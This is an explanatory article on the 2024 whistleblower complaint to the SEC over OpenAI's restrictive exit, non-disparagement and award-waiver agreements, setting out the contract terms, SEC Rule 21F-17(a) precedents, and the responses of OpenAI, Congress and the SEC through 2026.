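# The 2024 OpenAI whistleblower complaint to the SEC over restrictive employee agreements

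## The exit agreements, the Right to Warn letter and how the complaint became public

In June 2024, one or more current or former employees of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, filed a confidential complaint against it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Through a lawyer, Stephen Kohn, they alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements unlawfully discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Neither the complaint nor the OpenAI contracts attached to it have become public. The public record consists mainly of a seven-page letter from Kohn to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, and a separate batch of OpenAI contracts that former employees gave to the news site Vox in May. Kohn sent the letter on July 1, and The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) revealed it on July 13.

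The SEC enforces the laws on how companies raise money from investors and what they tell those investors. In the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, it began running a whistleblower programme that accepts confidential tips and pays an award when a tip leads to a successful enforcement action that is large enough. The law forbids employers to punish employees for reporting to the SEC. Someone who wants to stay anonymous even to the SEC has to file through a lawyer.

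A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids someone from revealing specified information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of a company, even if it is based only on public facts. In a general release, a person ordinarily gives up legal claims, such as a departing employee's claims over unpaid wages or unfair dismissal, but OpenAI's document with that title went well beyond giving up claims.

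Vested equity is a share in the company's value that an employee has already earned. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for one of the companies that handled staff equity, set a default schedule in which a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Technology workers usually treat vested equity like salary they have already been paid, and at OpenAI one person's vested equity could be worth millions of dollars.

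### How leaving OpenAI worked

The pressure on departing staff started in that equity contract, dated April 10, 2023. Section 7.5 gave a departing holder 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company and its other members. Without a signature, the holder's units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero". The section does not mention criticism or secrecy, so an employee who read it on joining would have had little reason to worry about free speech.

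In its exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told employees who resigned that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units. But under paragraph 24 of the general release that came with the letter, the release became void unless the employee signed it within seven days. Vox found this one-week limit in two of the cases it reviewed. When one employee asked for another week to go through the papers, a company representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". OpenAI told another, who wanted two more weeks, that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

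Paragraph 1 lists one thing the employee got for signing, the right to "retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date". OpenAI was therefore asking for new promises in exchange for equity people had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, described a threat to take back vested equity as "egregious and unusual".

The new promises were broad. In paragraph 14, the employee agreed not to make "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The paragraph has no end date and no exception for true statements. Paragraph 12 required the employee to keep "proprietary information" secret at all times unless OpenAI's chief operating officer consented in writing. The definition of that term extends beyond source code and trade secrets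 to "staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies".

Paragraph 10 also required the employee to keep the contract's terms confidential "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. The employee was liable if any of them talked. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who broke the story on May 17, 2024, described the restriction more strongly in a passage quoted by Futurism, writing that "Even acknowledging that the NDA exists is a violation of it." Paragraph 10 is slightly narrower, since it covers the terms and the settlement amount, but the difference is small in practice because a former employee who may not disclose the terms can hardly explain why they have stopped commenting on OpenAI.

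Departing employees who signed could still lose their equity at any time for the rest of their lives. Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI established a breach, it could recover what the employee had received under the agreement, including equity, along with its legal costs.

Vox described another way OpenAI applied pressure in a second report on May 22. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could not sell their equity on a stock market and depended on occasional sales that the company arranged, known as tender offers. One former employee declined to sign the first set of papers and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped mentioning cancellation of his units and told him that without a signature "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would still own the units but might never be able to sell them.

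Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had apologised on May 18 for the provision on cancelling equity, writing that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". The documents cast doubt on this. Gizmodo summarised them as showing that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that threatened former employees' equity, and Vox reported that Altman's signature was on the equity company's 2023 documents. The signature doesn't prove that he read every page, but it does show that the terms were in the company's founding papers for staff equity. Altman also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and Vox reported no case in which it had. By the end of May, before the whistleblowers went to the SEC in June, the company had promised to drop the equity threat and most of the non-disparagement terms.

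### Whether the release allowed reports to the government

The leaked release contained the term that matters most for the complaint, a carve-out exempting reports to the authorities from the duty of silence. Under paragraph 5, nothing in the agreement stops the employee from filing charges with any state or federal agency, or from "giving information to, or fully participating in, any claim, hearing or investigation" before one. OpenAI named two agencies as examples, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination, and the National Labor Relations Board, which handles union and workplace rights. It did not name the SEC, but the list is expressly open-ended. Paragraph 20, on arbitration, also preserves the right to complain to or communicate with government agencies. On a plain reading, someone who signed this version could still have gone to the SEC.

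But the carve-out came with limits on the money an employee could recover. In paragraph 5 the employee waives any "monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursues claims on the employee's behalf, and in paragraph 20 the employee waives further recovery "from OpenAI" for taking part in an investigation. A careful lawyer could argue that neither waiver covers a whistleblower award, because the SEC pays it, not OpenAI. A researcher with seven days to decide might well have concluded that they could never receive an award for a tip to the government.

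The wording would also have left a worried reader unsure what they could tell agencies in confidence-related matters. The permission to talk to agencies was in a paragraph about lawsuits. The duty of confidentiality came seven paragraphs later, with an exception for disclosures that the chief operating officer approved in writing. Paragraph 12 also kept the confidentiality agreement that employees signed on joining "in full force and effect", and it was not clear that a permission limited to the release would loosen that earlier agreement. If a court or agency ordered a former employee to speak, paragraph 14 required them to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly.

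This does not fully match the July 1 letter, in which, according to The Washington Post, Kohn alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for disclosing securities violations to the SEC. Paragraph 14 has no exemption naming the SEC, but the general carve-out in paragraph 5 applies to the whole agreement. Kohn may have been working from other contracts, such as those employees signed on joining, or from other versions of the exit papers, of which Vox alone posted three. He may also think that a general carve-out is not enough. The leaked release cannot settle the question, because it may not be among the contracts that the SEC received.

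### Daniel Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter

The system depended on people signing, and most did. One former employee wrote in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online discussion of who was still bound, that they had "signed the secret general release containing the non-disparagement clause" on leaving. Several others said there that they had not signed. Another had left before any equity vested, so OpenAI had nothing to withhold, and had never been under such an agreement.

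Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. His refusal, which became famous, risked vested equity that *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down once the press took an interest, but Kokotajlo could not have counted on that when he refused. His refusal was also valuable to outsiders, because he had not promised to keep the release's terms secret or to avoid criticising the company.

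He used that freedom within weeks. On June 4, 2024, eighteen days after Piper's first report, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies to let their staff speak about risk. Of the 13 signatories, 11 were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

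The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the capabilities and dangers of their systems that outsiders don't, have only weak duties to share this information with governments, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. In their view, employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements kept those employees quiet. The signatories said whistleblower law was not enough because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried them were "not yet regulated".

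So they asked the companies themselves for four commitments:

1. to make or enforce no agreement that forbids criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits;
2. to set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets and other intellectual property;
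4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first request reads like the reverse of the terms in OpenAI's exit papers. The fourth is the most radical, but the signatories qualified it by accepting that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should try it before going public.

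Kokotajlo's criticism at the time shows why they thought the law too narrow. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quoted him telling The New York Times that OpenAI's people were "recklessly racing to be the first there", meaning to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do anything a human can. Such recklessness may be very dangerous, but it is not by itself a violation that an employee can report.

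The SEC complaint argued that OpenAI's contracts were already unlawful, chiefly because SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the agency about a possible securities violation. It did not ask OpenAI for promises or depend on Congress regulating AI. This position is compatible with the open letter's. An engineer who believes that OpenAI misled its investors about safety testing can report that to the SEC, and a contract that stands in the way is a problem under present law. But the rule offers little to an engineer who believes only that a new model is too dangerous to build and that OpenAI has been honest about it, so the gap in the law that the open letter complained about remains.

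The complaint followed the open letter in the same month, but no public evidence shows whether the same people were behind both. Six of the letter's signatories are anonymous, as are Kohn's clients, so the two groups may overlap.

### From the SEC to the newspapers

Kohn is a partner in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a Washington law firm that represents whistleblowers. By its own account, the firm has fought unlawful NDAs since 1988 and filed the first successful SEC case against restrictive ones in 2015. Kohn wrote in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that one or more whistleblowers had contacted the firm about the legality of OpenAI's NDAs, and that the firm filed a formal complaint after reviewing them.

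The complaint went to the SEC in June 2024, but the exact date is not public. On July 1, Kohn followed it with the letter to Gensler, urging a vigorous and immediate investigation. The press learned of the complaint and the letter together, and the Post published its report on July 13. Its reporters had the letter but not the complaint, and later coverage relies on the same seven-page letter.

They got those pages from the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, after a copy of the letter went to Congress. Grassley's office also gave the letter to the Associated Press and said that legally protected whistleblowers had supplied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Whistleblower Network News called the letter "leaked", which is slightly misleading because a senator's office gave it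 to reporters. Grassley also gave the Post an accompanying statement, which said that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements "must change".

In a letter to Altman that August, Grassley (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, wrote that he had "sounded the alarm" about restrictive NDAs for over a decade. OpenAI's contracts raised the same issue at a private company, but the earlier efforts he cited concerned the federal government, such as agencies that had failed to apply a ban on gag terms.

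The number of people who complained is still unknown. Kohn headed his statement as attorney for a "Confidential AI Whistleblower", in the singular, but then wrote of "one or more" clients who were "employees or former employees". He also used "one or more" in the July 1 letter. The Post wrote of whistleblowers in the plural and quoted "one of the whistleblowers", who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. This suggests at least two people, but the evidence is weak given how carefully Kohn avoided giving a number. He was probably vague on purpose, because colleagues at OpenAI would know who had left, when, and on what terms, and even a head count or a job title could help them identify who had gone to the SEC.

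## What the complaint alleged and the law behind it

Kohn's July 1 letter set out four charges from his anonymous clients and cited SEC cases in its footnotes. All four depend on a rule that the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created its whistleblower programme. The SEC wrote the rule to stop employers from using contracts to undo much of that programme.

### Rule 21F-17(a)

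The rule bars anyone from doing anything "to impede an individual" who wants to tell SEC staff directly about "a possible securities law violation". Using a confidentiality agreement to block such a report breaks the rule, and so does merely threatening to use one. The only exception covers certain information that lawyers hold because they represent a client. This was still the wording in June 2026, according to *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulation.

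"Person" in the rule includes companies, whether or not their shares trade on a stock market, so the wording covered OpenAI even though it was private. The rule also isn't limited to employers. According to the law firm Proskauer, a federal court in New York held in 2021 that Collectors Coffee, an online auction platform for sports memorabilia, had broken the rule through confidentiality agreements with investors.

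A company can break the rule without ever enforcing the clause. The SEC established this in *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015), its first case about a restrictive confidentiality agreement. It wrote that it knew of no employee whom KBR's confidentiality statement had kept from talking to SEC staff, and of no occasion when KBR had enforced the statement. It found a violation anyway because the wording itself discouraged people from reporting. On this reading, Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity would be no defence.

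The rule's main limit is that it protects only reports about violations of securities law. An employee need not be certain that a violation took place, since a "possible" one is enough. But a fear that a model is dangerous falls outside the rule unless OpenAI misled investors about the danger.

The rule also applies only to reports made to the SEC. In *A Caution on the Limits of Authority*, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2022) agreed that the cash-transport company Brink's had broken the rule but objected to a term of its settlement with the SEC that made it protect reports to every federal, state and local agency. She argued that the SEC "plainly lacks statutory authority" to impose that term. If she is right, a contract that stopped an OpenAI employee from calling the Commerce Department would not violate Rule 21F-17(a), though it might violate some other law.

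### The four charges

Kohn first charged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for disclosing securities violations to the SEC. Reporting that a company has broken the law is bound to reflect badly on it. Someone who has promised never to disparage OpenAI to any third party could reasonably worry that the SEC counts as a third party, and that they would lose their equity if they sent it a tip.

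The precedent Kohn cited for this is a poor fit, because the paragraphs he pointed to in the SEC's *In the Matter of The Brink's Company* (2022) are about confidentiality, not disparagement. Brink's made new employees promise not to give confidential information, including financial information, to any third party without an executive's written permission. The order is more useful to Kohn on penalties. Two days after the KBR order, an outside lawyer sent Brink's a memo recommending an exception for whistleblowers. About a week later, Brink's lawyers instead added a clause charging $75,000, plus the company's legal fees, to anyone who broke the agreement. The SEC objected that employees had to choose between revealing themselves to Brink's as whistleblowers and risking those charges. An OpenAI employee with equity worth millions would have had more to lose, but applying the case to disparagement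 still requires an argument by analogy.

The second charge, that employees needed OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, is much closer to the precedents. KBR investigators had witnesses in internal inquiries sign a statement forbidding them to discuss the interview "without the prior authorization of the Law Department", and those who broke the rule could be fired. An employee who asked for permission would alert the company's lawyers to a possible report against it and lose their anonymity.

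Requiring employees to notify the company does much the same harm. Nicodemus reported in *Employees accuse OpenAI of illegal NDAs blocking whistleblower rights* that the letter also accused OpenAI of making employees tell the company about their communications with regulators. The SEC had objected to both kinds of term at BlueLinx, an Atlanta building-products distributor. According to the National Law Review, even BlueLinx employees who were legally required to disclose information had to notify the legal department in writing or get its written consent first.

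Kohn's firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, had brought the KBR case to the SEC on behalf of a whistleblower named Harry Barko, as it recounted in *SEC Charges Privately Held Company for Restrictive Separation Agreements* (2023). The firm also wrote that it had urged the SEC to adopt the rule.

The third charge concerned a duty to keep the agreements themselves secret. If a contract unlawfully stops people from reporting, the contract is the main evidence of the violation, and keeping it secret hides that evidence. Secrecy also makes it harder for signers to compare agreements and realise that the company is using the same terms on everyone.

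Kohn cited an SEC order against J.P. Morgan Securities, the bank's brokerage and investment advice business. Between 2020 and July 2023, the firm asked certain customers who received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 to sign a release. The SEC (2024) found that at least 362 did. Those customers had to keep secret the release's existence, its terms and any information about the disputed account. They could answer questions from the SEC but could not approach it first, and the SEC found this exception too narrow.

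The case supports Kohn's general point that a partial carve-out may not be enough. It doesn't show that secrecy about a contract's terms is always a violation on its own, because the customers also had to keep quiet about the underlying dispute. A former OpenAI employee who was free to tell the SEC everything, including the contract's terms, would be in a different position from those customers.

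Finally, Kohn alleged that OpenAI made employees waive whistleblower awards. People who report their employers may lose their jobs and struggle to find another in the same industry, and Congress created the awards partly to make that risk worth taking. Employees who believe they can't receive an award have less reason to come forward, even if their contract expressly permits it.

This charge had the most past cases behind it, with five settlements from 2016 to 2023, beginning with BlueLinx. BlueLinx added a waiver to its severance agreements in mid-2013. Departing employees had to accept it or risk losing their severance pay and other benefits, according to the SEC's *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016). About 160 people signed, according to JD Supra's *SEC Continues Crackdown on Severance*. They could still complain to the SEC, but if they did,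 they were "waiving the right to any monetary recovery".

### Monolith Resources and OpenAI's exposure

The closest comparison to OpenAI is probably Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company in Lincoln, Nebraska. Kohn's firm described it as the first privately held company that the SEC charged under the rule. From February 2020 to early March 2023, Monolith's separation agreements allowed departing employees to file a charge with any federal, state or local agency, but took away "the right to recover money damages or other individual legal or equitable relief" that an agency might award.

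Monolith had 236 employees, and only 22 agreements contained the clause. The law firm Wiley noted in *Think Because You Are a Private Company* (2023) that the SEC had no evidence that Monolith had enforced the clause or that the clause had kept anyone from contacting the agency. Monolith still agreed to pay $225,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2023) said that in setting the penalty it considered that Monolith had written to former employees to say they could accept whistleblower awards.

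OpenAI's leaked release had the same basic structure, allowing employees to go to the government but having them waive money. Monolith's waiver expressly covered relief awarded by an agency, while OpenAI's main waiver covered "monetary or other recovery" from claims that an agency pursued for the employee. That wording resembles BlueLinx's "monetary recovery", which the SEC treated as including whistleblower awards. OpenAI could reply that the SEC brings securities cases on the public's behalf, not the employee's, so its waiver would never apply to them. That is a reasonable argument about the wording, but it is a weaker answer to the SEC's question of whether the clause would discourage an ordinary employee from reporting.

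Monolith also partly supports OpenAI's position. The agreement in that case permitted contact with "any federal, state, or local agency" without naming the SEC, and the SEC's published objection was only to the waiver. This suggests that a general carve-out can be enough to cover reports themselves. If the contracts Kohn filed contained a carve-out like the one in the leaked release, that would weaken his first charge.

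The penalty is a poor guide to what OpenAI might have to pay, because the SEC's penalties have varied enormously:

| Case | Who signed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| KBR (2015) | Witnesses in internal investigations | $130,000 |
| BlueLinx (2016) | About 160 departing employees | $265,000 |
| Brink's (2022) | Nearly all of 2,000 to 3,000 new employees a year, for four years | $400,000 |
| Monolith (2023) | 22 departing employees | $225,000 |
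| J.P. Morgan (2024) | At least 362 customers | $18 million |

These penalties come to roughly $10,000 per signer at Monolith, $50,000 at J.P. Morgan and $50 or less at Brink's. The SEC clearly did not charge a fixed amount per contract, and the size and business of the company seem to matter more. Legal Dive pointed to another large penalty, $10 million in 2023 for the investment firm D.E. Shaw, which barred employees from disclosing confidential information to third parties, with no exception for reports to the SEC. J.P. Morgan Securities and D.E. Shaw are financial firms that the SEC supervises directly. OpenAI is not, which makes it more like Monolith, but it is far larger and richer than Monolith was. A penalty anywhere between Monolith's and those of the financial firms would have had some precedent.

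### What Kohn asked the SEC to do

Kohn's firm summarised his requests in a press release, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). He wanted the SEC to:

- make OpenAI hand over every contract containing a non-disclosure agreement;
- make it tell all past and current employees about the violations and about their right to report to the SEC;
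- fine it for the improper agreements;
- direct it to correct the "culture of secrecy" that they had created.

The letter's third request was for a fine for each improper agreement, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. That would have departed from the SEC's practice in the cases above. The request for notices was routine. KBR had to make reasonable efforts to contact everyone in the United States who had signed its statement since August 2011, and Brink's had to send people who had signed its agreement a copy of the SEC's order. The demand for every contract made sense because Kohn's clients could supply only the agreements they had, while OpenAI knew what it had asked everyone else to sign.

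OpenAI had promised to change its exit papers by the time Kohn wrote. He acknowledged this by referring to "prior NDAs" and asking the SEC to check the company's "current efforts" to comply, but he argued that the SEC should act anyway. A new contract doesn't help someone who signed the old one and still believes it binds them. KBR had paid a penalty even though it agreed to fix its wording, and J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million after rewriting its release and contacting the customers who had received it. Kohn also wanted to deter other AI companies, which might otherwise conclude that they could use unlawful terms until a newspaper found out and then drop them without penalty.

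The precedents support him on this point, but the SEC counts corrective changes in a company's favour when it settles. OpenAI's changes might therefore have reduced a penalty without removing the violation.

Kohn tried to add urgency by citing Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had issued in October 2023. The order directed federal agencies to work on reducing the risks of AI and declared that the government would enforce existing consumer protection laws against harms from it. Kohn argued that the order obliged the SEC to enforce Rule 21F-17(a) aggressively in the AI industry. This argument, the most political in the letter, lost its basis when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as Wiley reported in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). The revocation appeared in the Federal Register eight days later as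 *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It did not affect the legal case, because the rule had never depended on the order.

### Objections to the case

Nobody outside the case can check the charges against the contracts. Kohn quoted none of OpenAI's wording in his list of violations, and a word or two can decide whether a clause breaks the rule. The leaked release supports only some of his allegations. But the SEC had the exhibits, and a case like this depends mostly on documents, so the agency could compare the clauses with its earlier orders without first deciding whether an anonymous witness was telling the truth.

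Another objection is that the people complaining stood to gain financially. The SEC pays awards only when its sanctions exceed $1 million, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers*, and an award is 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. A penalty as large as J.P. Morgan's could therefore bring a whistleblower between $1.8 million and $5.4 million. Whistleblowers' lawyers commonly take a share. Kohn's firm openly asked for awards for people who report illegal NDAs, according to Whistleblower Network News. Fining OpenAI for every agreement, as Kohn requested, would also have made the $1 million threshold easier to pass.

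But the penalties against KBR, BlueLinx, Brink's and Monolith were all too small to qualify for a whistleblower award on their own. Someone who went to the SEC purely for money would have been betting that it would penalize OpenAI like a large bank. Congress also chose to pay whistleblowers knowing that some would come for the money, and a whistleblower's motives don't affect whether a clause is lawful. The financial interest is a reason to discount Kohn's strong language, such as his description of the agreements as "clear violations", but not much of a reason to doubt the documents.

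The complaint may also have covered more than contracts. Kohn said in his public statement that it asked for an investigation of "the underlying issues or misconduct" that employees might have been too intimidated to disclose. Neither that statement nor the four charges in the letter identified any such misconduct. The public documents give no grounds for assuming that OpenAI committed securities fraud, which would be far more serious than a faulty carve-out.

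Kohn made his strongest claim to The Washington Post, which reported him as saying that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret laws if they reported violations to federal authorities. None of the four charges in his letter includes such a threat, and breaking a contract ordinarily leads to a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution. The letter does cite a criminal law, but that law applies to people who retaliate against whistleblowers and carries a sentence of up to ten years.

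On a charitable reading, Kohn was thinking of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which his firm's fact sheet listed among the laws that OpenAI may have broken. Stealing trade secrets can be a federal crime. The Act protects people who disclose them in confidence to the government to report a suspected violation, and it requires employers to mention this protection in confidentiality contracts. A contract that warned employees about trade secret law but left out the protection could make a report to the SEC look like a crime. We can't tell whether OpenAI's contracts did this without seeing the exhibits. The four charges don't depend on Kohn's remark, which should carry little weight until someone publishes the exhibits.

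OpenAI could also have questioned the precedents themselves. KBR, BlueLinx, Brink's, Monolith and J.P. Morgan all settled without admitting the findings. The KBR and Brink's orders state that their findings are "not binding on any other person or entity". Companies often settle because fighting the case would cost more than the penalty, so these settlements show how the SEC interprets its rule but not whether a judge would agree. Some lawyers doubt that the SEC had the power to write so broad a rule, and one asked in the National Law Review's *Does SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend to Any Person* whether it can apply to everyone.

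The courts had given the SEC some support by then. *Still More On Whether The SEC Exceeded Its Authority*, a commentary by the law firm Allen Matkins, found one decision from the federal court in Manhattan that rejected the challenge to the SEC's power. The Collectors Coffee ruling also favored the SEC, but that company had tried to enforce its agreements against investors, and the SEC was also suing it for fraud. A case against OpenAI over unenforced clauses in employment contracts would have been harder to win in court than that one, and easier to settle.

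## How OpenAI, Congress and the SEC responded

OpenAI responded to the complaint through spokespeople, a letter to five senators and a post by Altman. It mostly pointed to changes it had made in May 2024, the month before Kohn filed, and never publicly answered the complaint charge by charge.

### OpenAI's position

When news of the complaint broke in July, spokesperson Hannah Wong said OpenAI had "made important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms". On August 1, her colleague Liz Bourgeois told The Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees who raised issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". She also said OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions "for all current and former employees back in May" and had updated its documents since.

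Altman posted on X the same day that he wanted current and former employees to "feel comfortable" raising concerns. He wrote that in May the company had also voided the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, a right he said "was never used".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had made a more careful statement a day earlier in his letter to the senators. According to NDTV, he pledged that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except in specific cases where the agreement was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Because of this exception, Bourgeois's "all" was too strong. People usually negotiate mutual agreements individually, often after a dispute. The number of people still bound by one at OpenAI is not public, but it may be small.

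### What the release emails left in force

OpenAI had emailed former staff after Vox's first report to release them from some of their promises. The emails were not all the same. In the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one person quoted an email in which OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another had received a narrower one, which released them from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" and nothing else. (A non-solicitation clause typically stops someone from recruiting their old colleagues or taking clients.)

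A former employee who had moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, doubted that the narrower release was legally sound, because the original agreement could be modified only in writing signed by both parties and OpenAI had sent an informal email. Someone who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wanted to announce that they were free to criticise the company, but they still seemed bound not to reveal that they had ever promised not to. They wrote to human resources for permission and got it. The people who started the discussion estimated that over 500 former staff may have signed, of whom only five had by then publicly reported their release.

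For most people, these emails dealt with Kohn's charge about non-disparagement. They did much less about his other three charges, which concerned consent, secrecy about the contracts and whistleblower awards.

A tip to the SEC about an AI company will nearly always contain internal information. As the METR employee pointed out, a non-disparagement clause matters only when someone criticises a company using public facts, because the confidentiality agreement already covers what they saw at work. The narrower email left the release's confidentiality clause, with its consent requirement, in place. Even the broader email may not have affected the separate confidentiality agreement that employees signed when they joined.

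Neither of the quoted emails mentions the waiver of awards. A former employee can be free to criticise OpenAI and call the SEC, and still believe they have signed away any award for doing so. A promise not to enforce the agreement does little to fix this, because the waiver can deter anyone who believes it is binding, even if OpenAI never enforces it. Monolith's letters to its former employees had addressed awards directly.

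The quoted emails also do not include the notice to staff that Kohn had asked for. OpenAI may have fixed the remaining terms in the updated documents that Bourgeois mentioned, but outsiders had only her description of those documents.

### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. In the three-page policy, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it "does not prohibit anyone" from reporting to the SEC or other agencies, or from giving them documents.

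The current version, from January 12, 2026, is 13 pages long and much clearer. OpenAI (2026) tells staff that "you are always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and that they need not notify the company first. Its examples of outside authorities include the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general, who accepts reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith, which it defines as reasonably believing that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention.

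For current staff, this directly addresses the charge about consent. It also goes well beyond Rule 21F-17(a), because an engineer may report a safety concern to a government body without having to connect it to securities law.

But OpenAI doesn't mention whistleblower awards in the policy's section on external reporting. The policy covers current staff and others working for OpenAI, and includes former employees only in an appendix on the European Union. Its "outside authorities" are all government bodies. OpenAI (2026) wrote on the web page introducing the policy that revealing trade secrets "remains prohibited" for current and former employees, subject to their right to make protected disclosures, which are reports they can't legally be punished for.

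AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of its 13 recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company. Its main reservation was that courts may not enforce the promise not to retaliate beyond what the law already requires. American technology companies generally reserve the right to dismiss people at will, and an internal policy doesn't normally override that right. It also doesn't change a release that someone signed in 2023.

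A dispute in autumn 2026 showed the limits of the policy's protection. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026), the three said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety. They denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

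In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Koch (2026) presented the firings as evidence that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than itself. They are advocates (Koch co-leads AIWI), and the facts are still in dispute. But even if the researchers' account is accurate, the policy would probably not have helped them much, because OpenAI promises to protect reports to government and Redwood is not a government body. The same document lists "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct.

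On October 29, 2026, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the firings. They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13.

### Three letters from Congress in 2024

Members of Congress sent OpenAI three letters within three weeks in the summer of 2024. They were reacting to the complaint and to a July 12 Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a May launch date. Bourgeois said the company "didn't cut corners". OpenAI had no legal duty to answer the letters, because Congress needs a subpoena to force a company to hand over documents.

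Four Democratic senators and an independent, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to OpenAI on July 22. Most of their questions were about safety commitments and cybersecurity. They also asked OpenAI to commit to not enforcing its non-disparagement agreements and to "removing any other provisions" that could penalise employees who raised concerns, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). Kohn called this "not sufficient" and asked what OpenAI would do to become a company "that welcomes oversight".

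OpenAI replied to the senators two weeks before their August 13 deadline. Kwon's letter met their request on non-disparagement, except for mutual agreements. NDTV's account of the letter includes no promise about consent requirements or award waivers, which the senators' broader wording would have covered.

Grassley's letter of August 1 was narrower and harder to answer with a general assurance. His staff had already asked OpenAI for records on July 19 and July 29, and his spokesperson told the Post that the company had not yet provided the employment agreements they wanted. Grassley now asked three questions, with answers due by August 15:

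1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements, and if so, could he have copies of the new versions?
2. How many requests had it received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had it permitted each disclosure?
3. How many SEC investigations had it been subject to since 2023, and what were their basis and outcome?

The question about requests tested the allegation that employees needed OpenAI's permission to talk to the government. If they did, OpenAI might have had records of people asking for it. An answer of zero would have been hard to interpret, since it could mean that nobody needed permission or that nobody dared to ask. OpenAI was the only party besides the SEC that would probably know the answer to the question about investigations.

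No reply to Grassley is public. Bourgeois's statement to the Post and Altman's post address part of his first question, but they don't include a contract or address his other two questions. Grassley introduced a whistleblower bill for AI workers in May 2025.

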